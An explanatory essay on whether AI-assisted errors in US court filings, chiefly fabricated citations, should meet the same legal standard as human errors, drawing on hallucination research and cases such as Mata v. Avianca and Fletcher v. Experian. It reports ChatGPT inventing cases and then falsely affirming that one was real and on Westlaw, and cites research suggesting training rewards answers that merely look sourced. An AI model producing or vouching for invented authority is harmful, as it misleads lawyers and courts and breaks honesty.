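# Should AI-assisted errors be judged by the same standard as human errors?

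## How AI errors reach a court, and what "the same standard" can mean

An AI-assisted error is a mistake in a person's work that came from an AI system's output and that the person did not catch. In court, the typical example is a brief that cites a decision no court ever issued, or quotes words that the cited decision does not contain. Both are fabricated citations, whether a person or an AI system made them up. Legal argument in the United States relies heavily on earlier decisions, so a judge who trusted such a brief would be applying made-up law. Both lawyers and self-represented litigants (people who appear in court without a lawyer) have filed such briefs.

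Courts and scholars disagree about whether AI errors need their own rules. On the AI-neutral view, the rules that governed filings before chatbots are enough, and they should apply to an error whether or not AI produced it. Others think AI errors differ so much in kind, in number or in how hard they are to spot that courts need AI-specific rules, whose text applies only when someone has used AI. People on both sides sometimes mean different things by "the same standard". Some mean what a lawyer has to do before filing, some mean how blameworthy she must be before a court may punish her, and others mean the size of the fine.

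### How a model produces a case that does not exist

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns statistical patterns from a huge body of text and writes by producing likely continuations. Some of these are false statements that read like fact, usually called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to two stages of training.

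During the first stage, pretraining, the model fits the patterns in its training text. Spelling has patterns. A stranger's birthday has none: either the model saw it often enough to retain it or it did not. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound from this. Use the model's own probabilities to sort plausible statements into valid and erroneous ones, and let err_iiv be the rate at which that sorting goes wrong. Then the rate err at which the model generates errors satisfies

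$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous plausible statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which tends to be small after pretraining. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so the middle term nearly vanishes, and a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will produce many false ones. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

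The case citation "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" gives a volume, a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model trained on many opinions will easily reproduce that format, but it can't work out from the format which case begins on page 1339 of volume 925, and the training text may contain very few mentions of a little-known case. The model can therefore produce a correctly formatted citation that does not lead to the case it names.

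Developers then adjust the model to make it useful, in a stage called post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests make it harder to train the habit out at this stage. Most of them give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always answers outscores one that admits uncertainty, much as a student gains by bluffing in an exam.

In an experiment from late 2026, reported in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions, 300 of them about US federal case law, to twelve openly available models at different stages of training. Adding a request for citations to the prompt sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models, which had been through pretraining only. The gap between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points, and longer answers did not account for it. Naboulsi suspects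 that training rewards answers that merely look sourced, but concedes that ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results. Under either explanation, a lawyer who asks a model to "give me cases that support this" is making the kind of request that raises the risk of fabrication.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested what models do when the correct answer is missing. The test used 5,314 multiple-choice items that ask what a cited case held. Demir replaced the correct holding with one from another case in 1,670 of them, and added a "none of these" option. Six text-generating models still selected a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of the altered items. The models ran with little or no reasoning effort and several were cheap, so I would not assume the percentages apply to the strongest current systems.

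Invention is only the crudest form of error. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the errors in real filings into five types: a citation that matches no case, a case name attached to another case's citation, a wrong page number, a quotation that does not appear in the decision, and a real case cited for something it does not support. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give an example of how hard to notice the last type can be. Someone who has lost a federal civil case against a government department asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer of "yes" cites a real and relevant federal rule that sets a 30-day limit, but the next paragraph of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

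### From the screen into a signed brief

Models differ widely in how often they invent citations. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and counted only the two most obvious types of error, non-existent cases and mismatched names. The early GPT-3.5 models got around 25 percent of their citations wrong, compared with 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 and 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Those models are old now, but *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering (2026)* notes hallucinations in filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026.

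A person still has to file a false citation before it reaches a court. *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (Gunder, 2024) describes two mistakes that lawyers make beforehand. They treat the chatbot as a search engine that retrieves documents, when it generates text, and they don't check its output. Lawyers had spent decades using research databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, which might miss a case but would not invent one, and they placed the same trust in a tool that had not proved reliable. Once the brief is filed, the opposing lawyer, the law clerks and the judge have to check the citations, largely by hand, and proving that a case does not exist can take much longer than reading a real one.

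### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely known instance came from a federal court in New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as filed too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs airline liability. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

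In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) reconstructed what followed. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's database subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and "falsely assumed was like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue the point, and it produced general legal discussion but no cases. He then typed "provide case law", "show me more cases", "give me some cases" and similar prompts, and ChatGPT generated cases in response.

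Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had checked it for flow and grammar but had not read any of the authorities it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The judge could not find several of them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed excerpts, which also came from ChatGPT. One "decision", *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim over the death of George Varghese, turns into the complaint of an Anish Varghese who missed a flight to New York, and stops without a conclusion. It names real judges as its authors. Schwartz had searched for the full text without finding it. When he later asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it generated a reply that the case was real and available on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

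Neither lawyer told the court where the cases had come from until May 25. They eventually acknowledged that six of the decisions did not exist. On June 22 Castel held the two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found bad faith, largely because of how the lawyers behaved once they had reason to doubt the cases. He also wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool for ...".

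### The rules that already applied

Castel relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs papers filed in federal trial courts. The text in the U.S. Code (2022) requires a lawyer to sign every pleading and motion, and a self-represented litigant to sign their own. By presenting the paper, the signer certifies four things to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances": that it has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will, and that its denials of fact have a basis. An invented case falls under the second of these, because it is not existing law and citing it is not an argument for changing the law.

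The rule does not define a reasonable inquiry. The advisory committee that revised it in 1983 listed some relevant circumstances, including how much time the signer had, whether she had to rely on her client for the facts, and whether she depended on another lawyer. The 1993 committee added that the signer's responsibility to the court is "nondelegable". Read together, the notes allow a lawyer to use other people's work, but she remains answerable for it. How much she must check depends on the circumstances, and neither committee was considering software that makes up sources.

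If a signer breaks the rule, the court may sanction any lawyer, law firm or party responsible, and a firm normally shares liability for its lawyers. The court may not fine a client for their lawyer's bad legal argument. Possible sanctions include a reprimand, compulsory training, a fine payable to the court, an order to pay the other side's costs, and a referral to the disciplinary authorities. The sanction must go no further than deterrence requires. The 1993 committee suggested that courts weigh whether the conduct was wilful or negligent, whether it was part of a pattern, and whether the person has legal training.

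An opposing party that wants sanctions must first serve its motion and wait 21 days. If the signer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the motion cannot go ahead. A judge can also act without a motion by issuing a show-cause order, which requires a person to explain why they should not be sanctioned. In that case, the signer has no 21-day period in which to avoid sanctions by withdrawing or correcting the paper.

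Besides Rule 11, lawyers owe a duty of candor under their state's professional rules. New York's version, which Castel quoted, forbids a lawyer to "knowingly make a false statement of fact or law" to a court or to leave an earlier material falsehood uncorrected. The word "knowingly" separates this duty from Rule 11. A lawyer who sincerely believes that a non-existent case is real may have failed to make the reasonable inquiry Rule 11 requires without having lied. If she learns the truth and doesn't tell the court, she can be in breach of both Rule 11 and the duty of candor.

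Courts can also punish abuse of their own process under their inherent power, which does not depend on any written rule. The Supreme Court has told judges to use this power with restraint, and Castel named it as an alternative basis for his order. It matters more where Rule 11 does not apply. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, based the fine on inherent power and on an appellate rule about conduct "unbecoming a member of the bar".

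### Five questions in one phrase

A person who says that AI-assisted errors should meet the same standard as human ones may be answering any of these questions:

1. Is the duty the same? Does a signer who used AI owe the court what every other signer owes?
2. Is the required care the same? Does a reasonable inquiry call for the same checks whether the sentence came from a chatbot or from a colleague?
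3. Does a court need the same degree of fault, such as carelessness, recklessness or dishonesty, before it may punish?
4. Is the penalty the same for the same harm and the same fault?
5. Must the signer disclose the tool, when nobody has to disclose an assistant or a library?

The answer can differ from one question to another, and existing law already allows some of these differences. The 1983 committee wrote that the standard is the same for self-represented litigants, but that courts may take account of their special circumstances, and that the lack of legal advice bears on the sanction. The duty is therefore the same, but the penalty sometimes differs. A judge who leaves Rule 11 unchanged but issues a standing order (an order covering every case before that judge) requiring parties to declare any use of AI answers yes to the first four questions and no to the last. Gunder accepts that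 failing to do proper research is an old kind of misconduct, but argues that Rule 11 is badly suited to punishing it when the cause is AI. She agrees with the AI-neutral view about the duty but disagrees about enforcement.

The care question is the most ambiguous, because one rule can require different things. "Reasonable under the circumstances" applies to everyone, and the source of a sentence is surely one of the circumstances. Someone can therefore defend Rule 11 as written, without exception, and still expect more checking of a chatbot's output than of a trusted colleague's memo. Whether that counts as "the same standard" depends on whether "standard" refers to the rule's wording or to what a lawyer has to do in a given case.

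### One false quotation, five sources

One of the quotations that Elrod's court listed was "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices," which Hersh's brief attributed to *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx*, a real 1990 Supreme Court decision. Suppose this sentence, with the same page reference, appears in five briefs in five different cases.

In one, the lawyer had read *Cooter* years earlier, remembered the gist and typed it from memory inside quotation marks. In another, a junior colleague wrote the sentence in her research notes as a paraphrase, someone added quotation marks while tidying the notes, and a partner signed the brief. In a third, the lawyer copied the sentence from a summary on a commercial database without opening the decision. In a fourth, she asked a chatbot for a line from *Cooter* about fee-shifting and pasted what it produced. In the last, she knew of no such line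 and made one up.

Careless legal research and faulty citations existed before chatbots. Gunder cites the *Black's Law Dictionary* entry for "headnote lawyer", a lawyer who relies on the summaries printed above judicial opinions instead of reading the opinions. Liu and colleagues point to a made-up citation in a 2009 federal case in Puerto Rico, and their checking software found more than ten citation slips by human authors in briefs that predate language models. The slips the software found were typing errors, however, such as a wrong digit, which are very different from invented sentences.

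All five signers had the same duty because they certified the same thing, and the sentence is equally false in each brief. The lawyer who made it up also broke the duty of candor when she filed, because she knew it was false. Do the other four break that duty too if the opposing side points out the problem and they say nothing?

A standard of care could require the signer to open *Cooter* at the cited page and look for the words, which would have caught the error every time. Or it could sometimes let her skip that check when a careful colleague or a well-edited database has a track record that justifies some trust. In that case, a chatbot's error rate is relevant, and so is the junior's. Hardly anyone has measured the junior's, and a lawyer's confidence in her own memory is probably the least tested of all.

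Fault is harder to tell from the page, since the five briefs look identical. The lawyer who trusted her memory, the partner, and the lawyer who copied the summary all believed the quotation. The lawyer who used the chatbot may have believed it too, and her belief was easier to excuse in early 2023 than it is in late 2026. A court could judge her by what she actually believed or by what any lawyer should have known by then. LoDuca's position in *Mata* is comparable to the partner's, because he too relied on someone else, a colleague of more than 25 years. His lawyers cited *Braun*, a 2015 case in which a court declined to sanction an associate who had innocently relied on a client's sworn statement and a partner's communications. Castel distinguished that case because nothing had given the associate a reason to suspect a falsehood.

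The penalties for purely human falsehoods also don't provide a clear scale for judging those that involve AI. Castel's order mentions a lawyer who used ellipses to change what a court had held, whom an appeals court admonished but did not sanction. It also mentions a lawyer who was convicted of a crime for circulating a forged court order. It is unclear where a pasted quotation belongs on that range. The source of an error also affects who else can be held responsible. If the error came from a colleague's notes, the court can sanction the colleague and the firm. The chatbot's developer and the database's publisher are not lawyers or parties in the case, so under Rule 11 the signer and her firm are responsible for errors that come from those products.

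Rule 11 requires a signer to give her name and contact details, but not to say whether she quoted from memory or who did the research. Requiring her to disclose AI use therefore seems to single out chatbots, but AI tools are hard to separate from legal databases. Hersh blamed her false quotations on summaries from well-known legal sites. The court read those sites' summaries of the cited cases, found none of the quotations, and noted that two of the other sources she named were themselves generative AI products. In October 2026, Demir reports, another federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking propositions from an AI tool inside Westlaw without checking them. A requirement to disclose AI use would have to specify whether that counts as consulting a database or a chatbot.

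## The argument that misconduct is the same whatever tool produced it

The AI-neutral view is the conclusion of an argument with four premises:

1. The duty attaches to the signature, so whoever signs a filing answers for its contents.
2. The signer cannot pass that duty on, either to another person or to a machine.
3. A fabricated citation does the same harm to the court and the opposing party wherever it came from.
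4. The existing rules already reach the conduct.

Joshua Cottle, a lawyer in San Antonio, made most of this argument in a short email in November 2023, when the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi was considering a rule about AI. The court published his email with other comments on the rule (Fifth Circuit, 2024). Cottle wrote that nobody can escape the duty to argue truthfully by "blaming their associates, paralegals, or GPTs", and that a lawyer's misreading of a case and a chatbot's invented authority are equivalent mistakes. He included a second version of the argument, which ChatGPT had written and he had shortened.

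Someone can accept that the signer is always responsible and the harm is always the same, and still want a new rule because people keep breaking the old ones. The four premises also do not establish how much checking by a lawyer is enough.

### The signer's duty

*Park v. Kim* (2024), decided by the Second Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New York, is an early appellate statement of the AI-neutral view. Jae Lee, the plaintiff's lawyer, had filed a reply brief that cited only two court decisions, and the judges could not find one of them. Lee explained that she had searched at length for authority on a point about injured workers' wages, which she thought uncontroversial, and had found none. She then asked ChatGPT, which had once helped her with an unrelated question, and cited the case it produced without reading it or confirming that it existed.

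The court held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at the very least, to read the authorities they rely on. It could "think of no other way" to ensure that existing law supports an argument. Lee had suggested that the court advise lawyers to be careful with the new technology, but the judges answered that a licensed attorney does not need an AI rule to know that her submissions must be accurate. They referred Lee to the court's Grievance Panel and ordered her to give her client a copy of the decision, in Korean if necessary.

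That answer works for a licensed attorney. A self-represented litigant signs the same certification without the training, and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Even opponents of AI rules accept this. In *New Court Rules For AI*, David Lat quotes the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi, who says that every such filing so far came from a lawyer who hadn't bothered to check or from "a self-represented litigant who did not know better". One of Lat's readers replied that this is exactly why an extra certification would help, since it would prompt an otherwise innocent person to check.

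Some people's ignorance of the risk is a good reason to warn them, but a court can do that without changing anyone's duty. Whoever signs a filing is responsible for it, including a layperson, though a judge may give a layperson a lighter penalty. Ignorance is also becoming a weaker excuse. Elrod wrote in February 2026 that if lawyers could ever plead ignorance of the risk, they certainly no longer can.

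### What a lawyer can hand over

Lawyers often delegate work. Andrew Lee, a New Orleans lawyer who also wrote to the Fifth Circuit, cited a 1989 Louisiana Supreme Court decision that lets a lawyer use lay researchers and drafters for almost anything, provided that she vouches for the work and exercises the professional judgment herself. He reasoned that because a chatbot is not a lawyer, the ethics rule on supervising nonlawyers already covers it. In April 2026 the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan considered an AI case, *United States v. Farris*, under the same rule. It removed an appointed lawyer who had drafted his client's appeal briefs with AI and denied him payment for the work, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

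Ambrogi goes too far when he tells Lat that using AI is "no different than the use of an associate". An associate has a licence to lose, and a partner can ask her how she found a case. A competent associate also says so when the law offers no support for a point. Jae Lee had already found nothing herself, and ChatGPT gave her a case anyway. Judge Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, quotes an earlier court's observation that hallucinations are more likely where little or no authority exists, which is where a lawyer most wants help.

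But lawyers rely on Westlaw for the text of a decision without checking it against the printed volume, and nobody calls that improper delegation. They can do this because, as Gunder notes, such databases have earned that trust. How much work a lawyer may delegate therefore depends on how reliable the helper is, and chatbots, associates and databases differ in reliability.

The second premise holds if it is only about responsibility. Lee can give the research to anyone or anything, but she is still responsible for the result. The premise does not imply that she may trust every helper equally.

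### The same harm from a less obvious fake

Carolyn Elefant, a Maryland lawyer, gave the Fifth Circuit a much older example of invented law. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in a 1972 Supreme Court case, described a prisoner who made up citations when he ran short of real ones. The prisoner invented cases such as *Aesop v. Fables* and *Dogood v. The Planet Earth*, placed them in volumes that did not exist, and wrote an eloquent decision for each. The decisions circulated among other prisoners who drafted their own court papers, and several started citing them. Elefant also lists lawyers who relied on overruled decisions and on a statute that no legislature had passed. In her view, ChatGPT exposed a problem the profession had long ignored.

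A judge would doubt a case called *Aesop v. Fables* without looking it up. Elrod points out that hallucinations now often take the form of false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. A clerk who looks up the case will find it, and must then read the cited pages to discover that the quotation isn't there. The time spent checking is part of the harm, and a plausible fake takes longer to check than an obvious one.

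However, a dishonest lawyer who writes a plausible quotation by hand wastes just as much of the clerk's time. The extra work comes from how convincing the quotation is, and a judge can take that into account without asking who or what wrote it. The premise therefore holds for any one citation, but it doesn't cover the total harm. If a tool lets people produce convincing fakes in seconds, the courts can suffer far more harm overall even if each fake does no more damage than before.

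### The rule that the Fifth Circuit dropped

The proposal that Cottle, Lee and Elefant opposed was modest. The Fifth Circuit's *Notice of Proposed Amendment to 5th Cir. R. 32.3* would have added a third item to the certificate in which filers already confirm their word count and typeface. A lawyer or self-represented litigant would have ticked one of two boxes to certify either that nobody had used generative AI in drafting the document, or that someone had and a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy, including citations and legal analysis. If the certificate was materially false, the court could have struck the document and sanctioned the signer.

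The court posted the notice in November 2023 and took comments until January 4, 2024. Elrod counted thirteen comments in her opinion, but the court's index lists seventeen. Many argued that misconduct is the same whatever tool produced it. Brian King, of New Orleans, observed that a lazy lawyer could always have pasted in text from an unrelated brief on the internet, and that no court had needed a special rule against it. Others objected to the wording. Elefant had used an ordinary search tool to find her cases and could not tell whether it used generative AI. Andrew Gould, a Houston appellate lawyer, worried that judges would be more sceptical of a brief whose author had ticked the AI box, even if the author had used the tool responsibly.

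Some writers thought the proposal too weak. Gary Sasso, president of the law firm Carlton Fields, called it "almost worse than no policy at all". He argued that a junior lawyer can confirm that every case in an AI draft exists and is described accurately, but if nobody did the research, nobody knows which adverse cases or better arguments the draft left out. A brief can pass every citation check and still be poor work, and the AI-neutral argument doesn't address that problem because it is about false statements.

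Judge Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, and Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo, suggested keeping the requirement to check filings but removing the reference to AI. Under their wording, every filer would certify that "all citations and legal analysis has been reviewed for accuracy". The court did not adopt that either, and in June 2024 it abandoned the plan after largely negative comments from lawyers, as eDiscovery Today's *No Generative AI Certification Rule for 5th Circuit* (2024) reported. The Fifth Circuit's *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* reminds filers that they must already check their papers carefully, and adds: "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense." Under this wording, using AI neither creates an offence nor excuses one, which is the AI-neutral position.

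### *Fletcher v. Experian*

The same court had to apply that position in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the case that produced the false *Cooter* quotation. The appeal challenged a trial judge's order that the lawyer Shawn Jaffer and his firm pay about $33,000 for suing two companies without "even a minimal investigation". The court set the order aside in January 2026 because Jaffer had not had enough opportunity to defend himself. But by then the judges had read the reply brief that his colleague Heather Hersh had signed.

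In December 2025 they had issued a show-cause order listing 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. The brief attributed four of the quotations to one real Supreme Court decision, *Fox v. Vice*, and paired another with a concession that the opposing party had never made. It also said that a decision had reversed a sanctions award when the decision had affirmed it, and that no one had served a formal Rule 11 motion when the other side had.

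Hersh first answered that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", and did not mention AI. The judges did not find this credible and sent her more questions. She then admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs, and she continued to blame "paraphrased summaries" without identifying any. When the court asked how she had verified the brief, she described no steps, and the court concluded that she had taken none. It found that AI had drafted a substantial part, if not all, of the brief, and thought she had probably used AI on her response to the show-cause order too. Another judge had found her reckless in June 2025 but had not fined her.

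The court, in an opinion by Elrod, fined her $2,500 and said that the sanction would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming. It briefly addressed whether AI calls for different treatment, saying that the technology may be new, "but the same sanctions rules apply", and that those rules are "well equipped" for such cases.

The court's finding about AI mattered mainly because Hersh had given a misleading account of where the quotations came from. A lawyer who blamed a public database for sentences her paralegal had made up would have misled the judges in the same way.

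### *Whiting v. City of Athens*

A month later the Sixth Circuit, the court that decided *Farris*, imposed much heavier sanctions without establishing that anyone had used AI. The lawyers Van Irion and Russ Egli had brought three appeals over a dispute at a 2022 fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. In his opinion of March 13, 2026, Bush counted over two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in their briefs. In one brief they complained that the trial judge had sanctioned them without warning, although the city had filed a motion asking for that sanction.

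The court ordered them to supply a copy of every authority they cited and to say who wrote the briefs, whether they used generative AI, and how they checked the citations. They provided none of this, and told the court that its order was void because a clerk had signed it and that the judges wanted to harass them.

The court did not find that either man used AI, as LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) also noted. The opinion mentions AI only in the unanswered question, in a footnote about hallucinations, and in a comparison with other courts that had punished "the misuse of AI". The court sanctioned the lawyers for the false citations, the false statements about the record and their defiance. Bush quoted a California court to say that a lawyer must personally have read and checked every citation in a filing, whether it came from AI or from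 anywhere else. Each lawyer had to pay $15,000, and together they had to pay the other side's reasonable legal fees for all three appeals and double its costs.

*Whiting* shows a practical advantage of the AI-neutral view that its supporters seldom mention. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog supposes that the judges did not know whether the two lawyers had used AI, because the lawyers would not say. Under a neutral rule, the court only had to look for the cited cases, whereas a rule that applied only to AI users would have required it to prove AI use first, and the lawyers held the best evidence of that.

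The court also distinguished errors by kind rather than by the tool that produced them. It did not count typing mistakes and sloppy citations, because careless drafting alone could explain them. The Fifth Circuit appears to have made such a mistake in its notice telling lawyers to be accurate, which cites Rule 6(b)(1)(B), on bankruptcy appeals, instead of Rule 46(b)(1)(B).

*Whiting* is an easy test of equal treatment, though, because both lawyers had been disciplined before for lack of candor and both defied a court order. A court can punish that conduct without settling the status of chatbots. A lawyer who makes an honest mistake with a chatbot and apologises at once would be a harder case.

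### Reaching the conduct and stopping it

In 2024 Gunder doubted that existing rules would reach such a lawyer. Rule 11 does not cover discovery papers, it lets a signer withdraw a challenged filing within 21 days, and its drafters wanted judges acting on their own initiative to impose sanctions only in serious cases. She expected that courts would generally be unable to use it against people who were merely negligent. But Alberto Rodriguez finds in *Harboring No Hallucinations* (2026) that many federal judges have treated even unintentional reliance on fictitious cases as a clear violation and sanctioned it, although others have declined to.

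The gaps are easier to see on appeal. Bush relied on Rule 38, which covers frivolous appeals but allowed him to award only costs and legal fees. To impose the $15,000 fines he needed inherent power, which his court allows only for bad faith or something close to it. An honest but careless lawyer would probably avoid such a fine, though she might still face discipline under the appellate rule on "conduct unbecoming" that Elrod used. The rules cover fabricated citations, but a judge may have to combine two or three rules to impose the sanction she wants.

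Whether the rules deter anyone is a separate question. In early 2024 Lat asked whether "a few highly unusual fiascos" justified new burdens on every lawyer, and Andrew Lee told the Fifth Circuit that it had anecdotes, not data. That was a fair point then. When the Second Circuit decided *Park*, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case* called it the thirteenth such case its author had seen in a year. Elrod's opinion cites a database that had identified 239 cases involving American lawyers by February 18, 2026. A blogger's tally isn't directly comparable to a systematic database, so the growth rate is uncertain, but these cases are no longer highly unusual.

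The judges who apply the neutral rules say much the same. Elrod wrote that the problem is "getting worse—not better", and Bush that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate". Rodriguez blames the incentives, because skipping the check saves time and money in every case, while individual lawyers in his sample paid penalties of between $250 and $7,500. He wants to amend Rule 11 to explain what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves, remove the 21-day protection for hallucinated law, and make it easier to compensate the other side.

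Defenders of the existing rules can answer that poor deterrence calls for tougher enforcement, which need not mention AI. In *Whiting*, for example, Bush set the fine at $15,000 partly because lower ones had failed. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* argues that a judge who suspects a lawyer of not reading her AI output should enforce Rule 11 against that lawyer and leave everyone else alone. Most of Rodriguez's proposals would also work if they referred to "non-existent authority" instead of AI. Still, Elrod's statement that the rules are well equipped is hard to reconcile with her statement that things are getting worse, since the rules define the misconduct well enough but so far have not done much to prevent it.

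### One standard, different amounts of checking

An example with invented figures shows how the same rule can require more checking from one lawyer than from another. Suppose that two briefs contain 30 citations each. One lawyer researched and wrote hers by hand, and each citation has a 0.1 percent chance of being false. The other has an unchecked AI draft, in which the chance is 3 percent. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance that a brief contains at least one false citation is

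$$1-(1-0.001)^{30}\approx 0.03 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-0.03)^{30}\approx 0.60$$

Suppose also that a full check costs $750 and catches everything, and that filing a brief with any false citations causes a loss of $10,000.

| Invented example | Written by hand | Unchecked AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false citation | about 3% | about 60% |
| Expected loss without a check | about $300 | about $6,000 |
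| Cost of the check | $750 | $750 |
| Does the check pay for itself? | No | Yes |

In 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the loss multiplied by its probability. Under this formula, only one of the two lawyers should spend the $750, because the source of her draft is one of the circumstances that determine how much care she owes.

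The result for the AI draft does not depend much on the exact error rate. With these costs, checking is worthwhile whenever more than about 0.26 percent of citations (one in 385) are false. Liu and colleagues measured a rate well above that even for the best GPT-4o release. If a future tool's rate fell below one in 385, the formula would give the same result for its drafts as for the handwritten one, and nobody would have to amend a rule. King had something like this in mind when he told the Fifth Circuit that rules about AI were "bound to become relics".

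Real errors are not independent, however. Ten of Hersh's 16 false quotations came from four cases. When errors cluster, fewer briefs contain any error at a given overall rate, and a few spot checks are more likely to expose a bad one. Coale (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*, treats the repetition as a warning sign because a model that keeps citing one case for similar propositions may be rearranging its words. He also tells lawyers not to use a general-purpose chatbot for legal research. The rule in *Fletcher* is neutral, but advice on complying with it is full of detail about particular tools.

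Some judges reason similarly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* reports that Judge Kai Scott said in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations* that checking becomes "even more important" when the technology is known to be unreliable. Another court went further after a Stanford professor admitted that he had drafted an expert declaration with AI and that it contained fake citations. The court suggested that, although the wording of Rule 11 hasn't changed, a reasonable inquiry may now require lawyers to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the output. The lawyer who writes ndtexblog objects that a declaration under penalty of perjury is enough assurance unless there are obvious warning signs.

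### Do courts weigh the cost?

Much of what the appeals courts have written suggests that they don't make this calculation. *Park* says that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on, and *Whiting* says the same of every citation, whatever its source. Neither makes an exception for a brief whose author has a good record, so the lawyer with the handwritten draft must also read all 30 authorities.

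In practice this flat requirement adds very little work for her, because she presumably read the cases when she chose them. It adds a lot of work for people who have not read them, such as the lawyer with the AI draft or one who copied a page from an old brief. The flat rule and the cost calculation therefore demand extra work from much the same people.

A court that does weigh costs could also arrive at the flat rule. The $10,000 in the example might cover a fine and some embarrassment, but it leaves out much of the opposing side's expense, the judge's time and the risk of a wrong decision. Once the total loss passes about $25,400, the $750 check costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent, even for the handwritten brief. In *Whiting* the two fines alone came to $30,000, and Bush wrote that the court had to verify every citation. A flat rule also saves judges from hearing evidence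 about error rates.

The requirement still depends partly on circumstances. Rule 11 asks for an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances". A judge in the Southern District of New York warns lawyers about failing to exercise "due care", a term from negligence law, in reviewing AI-assisted work. Bush imposed no sanctions for sloppy citations. The courts seem to require at minimum that a lawyer has read each authority, and to let circumstances determine the rest. Reading each authority would expose an invented case, whether a person or an AI invented it. Whether the signer should also question her expert about AI, or check an associate's quotations word by word, depends on what she has reason to suspect.

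The opinions are less clear about who must do the reading. *Park* requires "attorneys" to read the cases, and Bush's wording requires "a lawyer" to have done so, which may allow a partner to rely on an associate who has read them. Neither opinion similarly allows a partner to rely on a chatbot.

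## Careless, reckless or dishonest: how much fault is required

A lawyer who files a non-existent case has failed to read her authorities, whatever she was thinking. But whether a court can punish her often depends on her state of mind, and this is where AI most clearly changes the facts. Before chatbots, a person had to make the case up and normally knew it was false, as did the prisoner who cited *Aesop v. Fables*. Sharp and Johnson (2025), in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough*, mention an English barrister who deliberately had someone else put a fake authority before a court. He went to prison for 12 months and lost his right to practise.

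Because chatbots can invent cases, a lawyer can now file a fake one without anyone having meant to deceive. The filing looks the same as a deliberate fabrication, but a judge can no longer treat the invented case as near-proof of a lie. On the question of dishonesty, a finding that a chatbot made up the case is better for the lawyer than a finding that she did.

### The fault each rule requires

Courts apply an objective standard when they ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done, and a subjective one when they ask what this lawyer knew or believed. Carelessness, or negligence, means failing to meet the objective standard. Recklessness usually means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Bad faith has no single definition, but it requires more than carelessness.

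| Source of power | Fault required |
|---|---|
| Rule 11, on the opposing party's motion | Objectively unreasonable conduct |
| Rule 11, on the court's own initiative | Bad faith in the Second Circuit and several others; objectively unreasonable conduct in some courts |
| Inherent power (US) | Bad faith or, in the Sixth Circuit, something close to it |
| Duty of candor (New York) | Knowingly making a false statement, or failing to correct one |
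| Order to pay wasted costs (England) | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct |
| Barristers' duty not to mislead (England) | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Contempt of court (England) | Knowledge that the material is false, or no honest belief that it is true |

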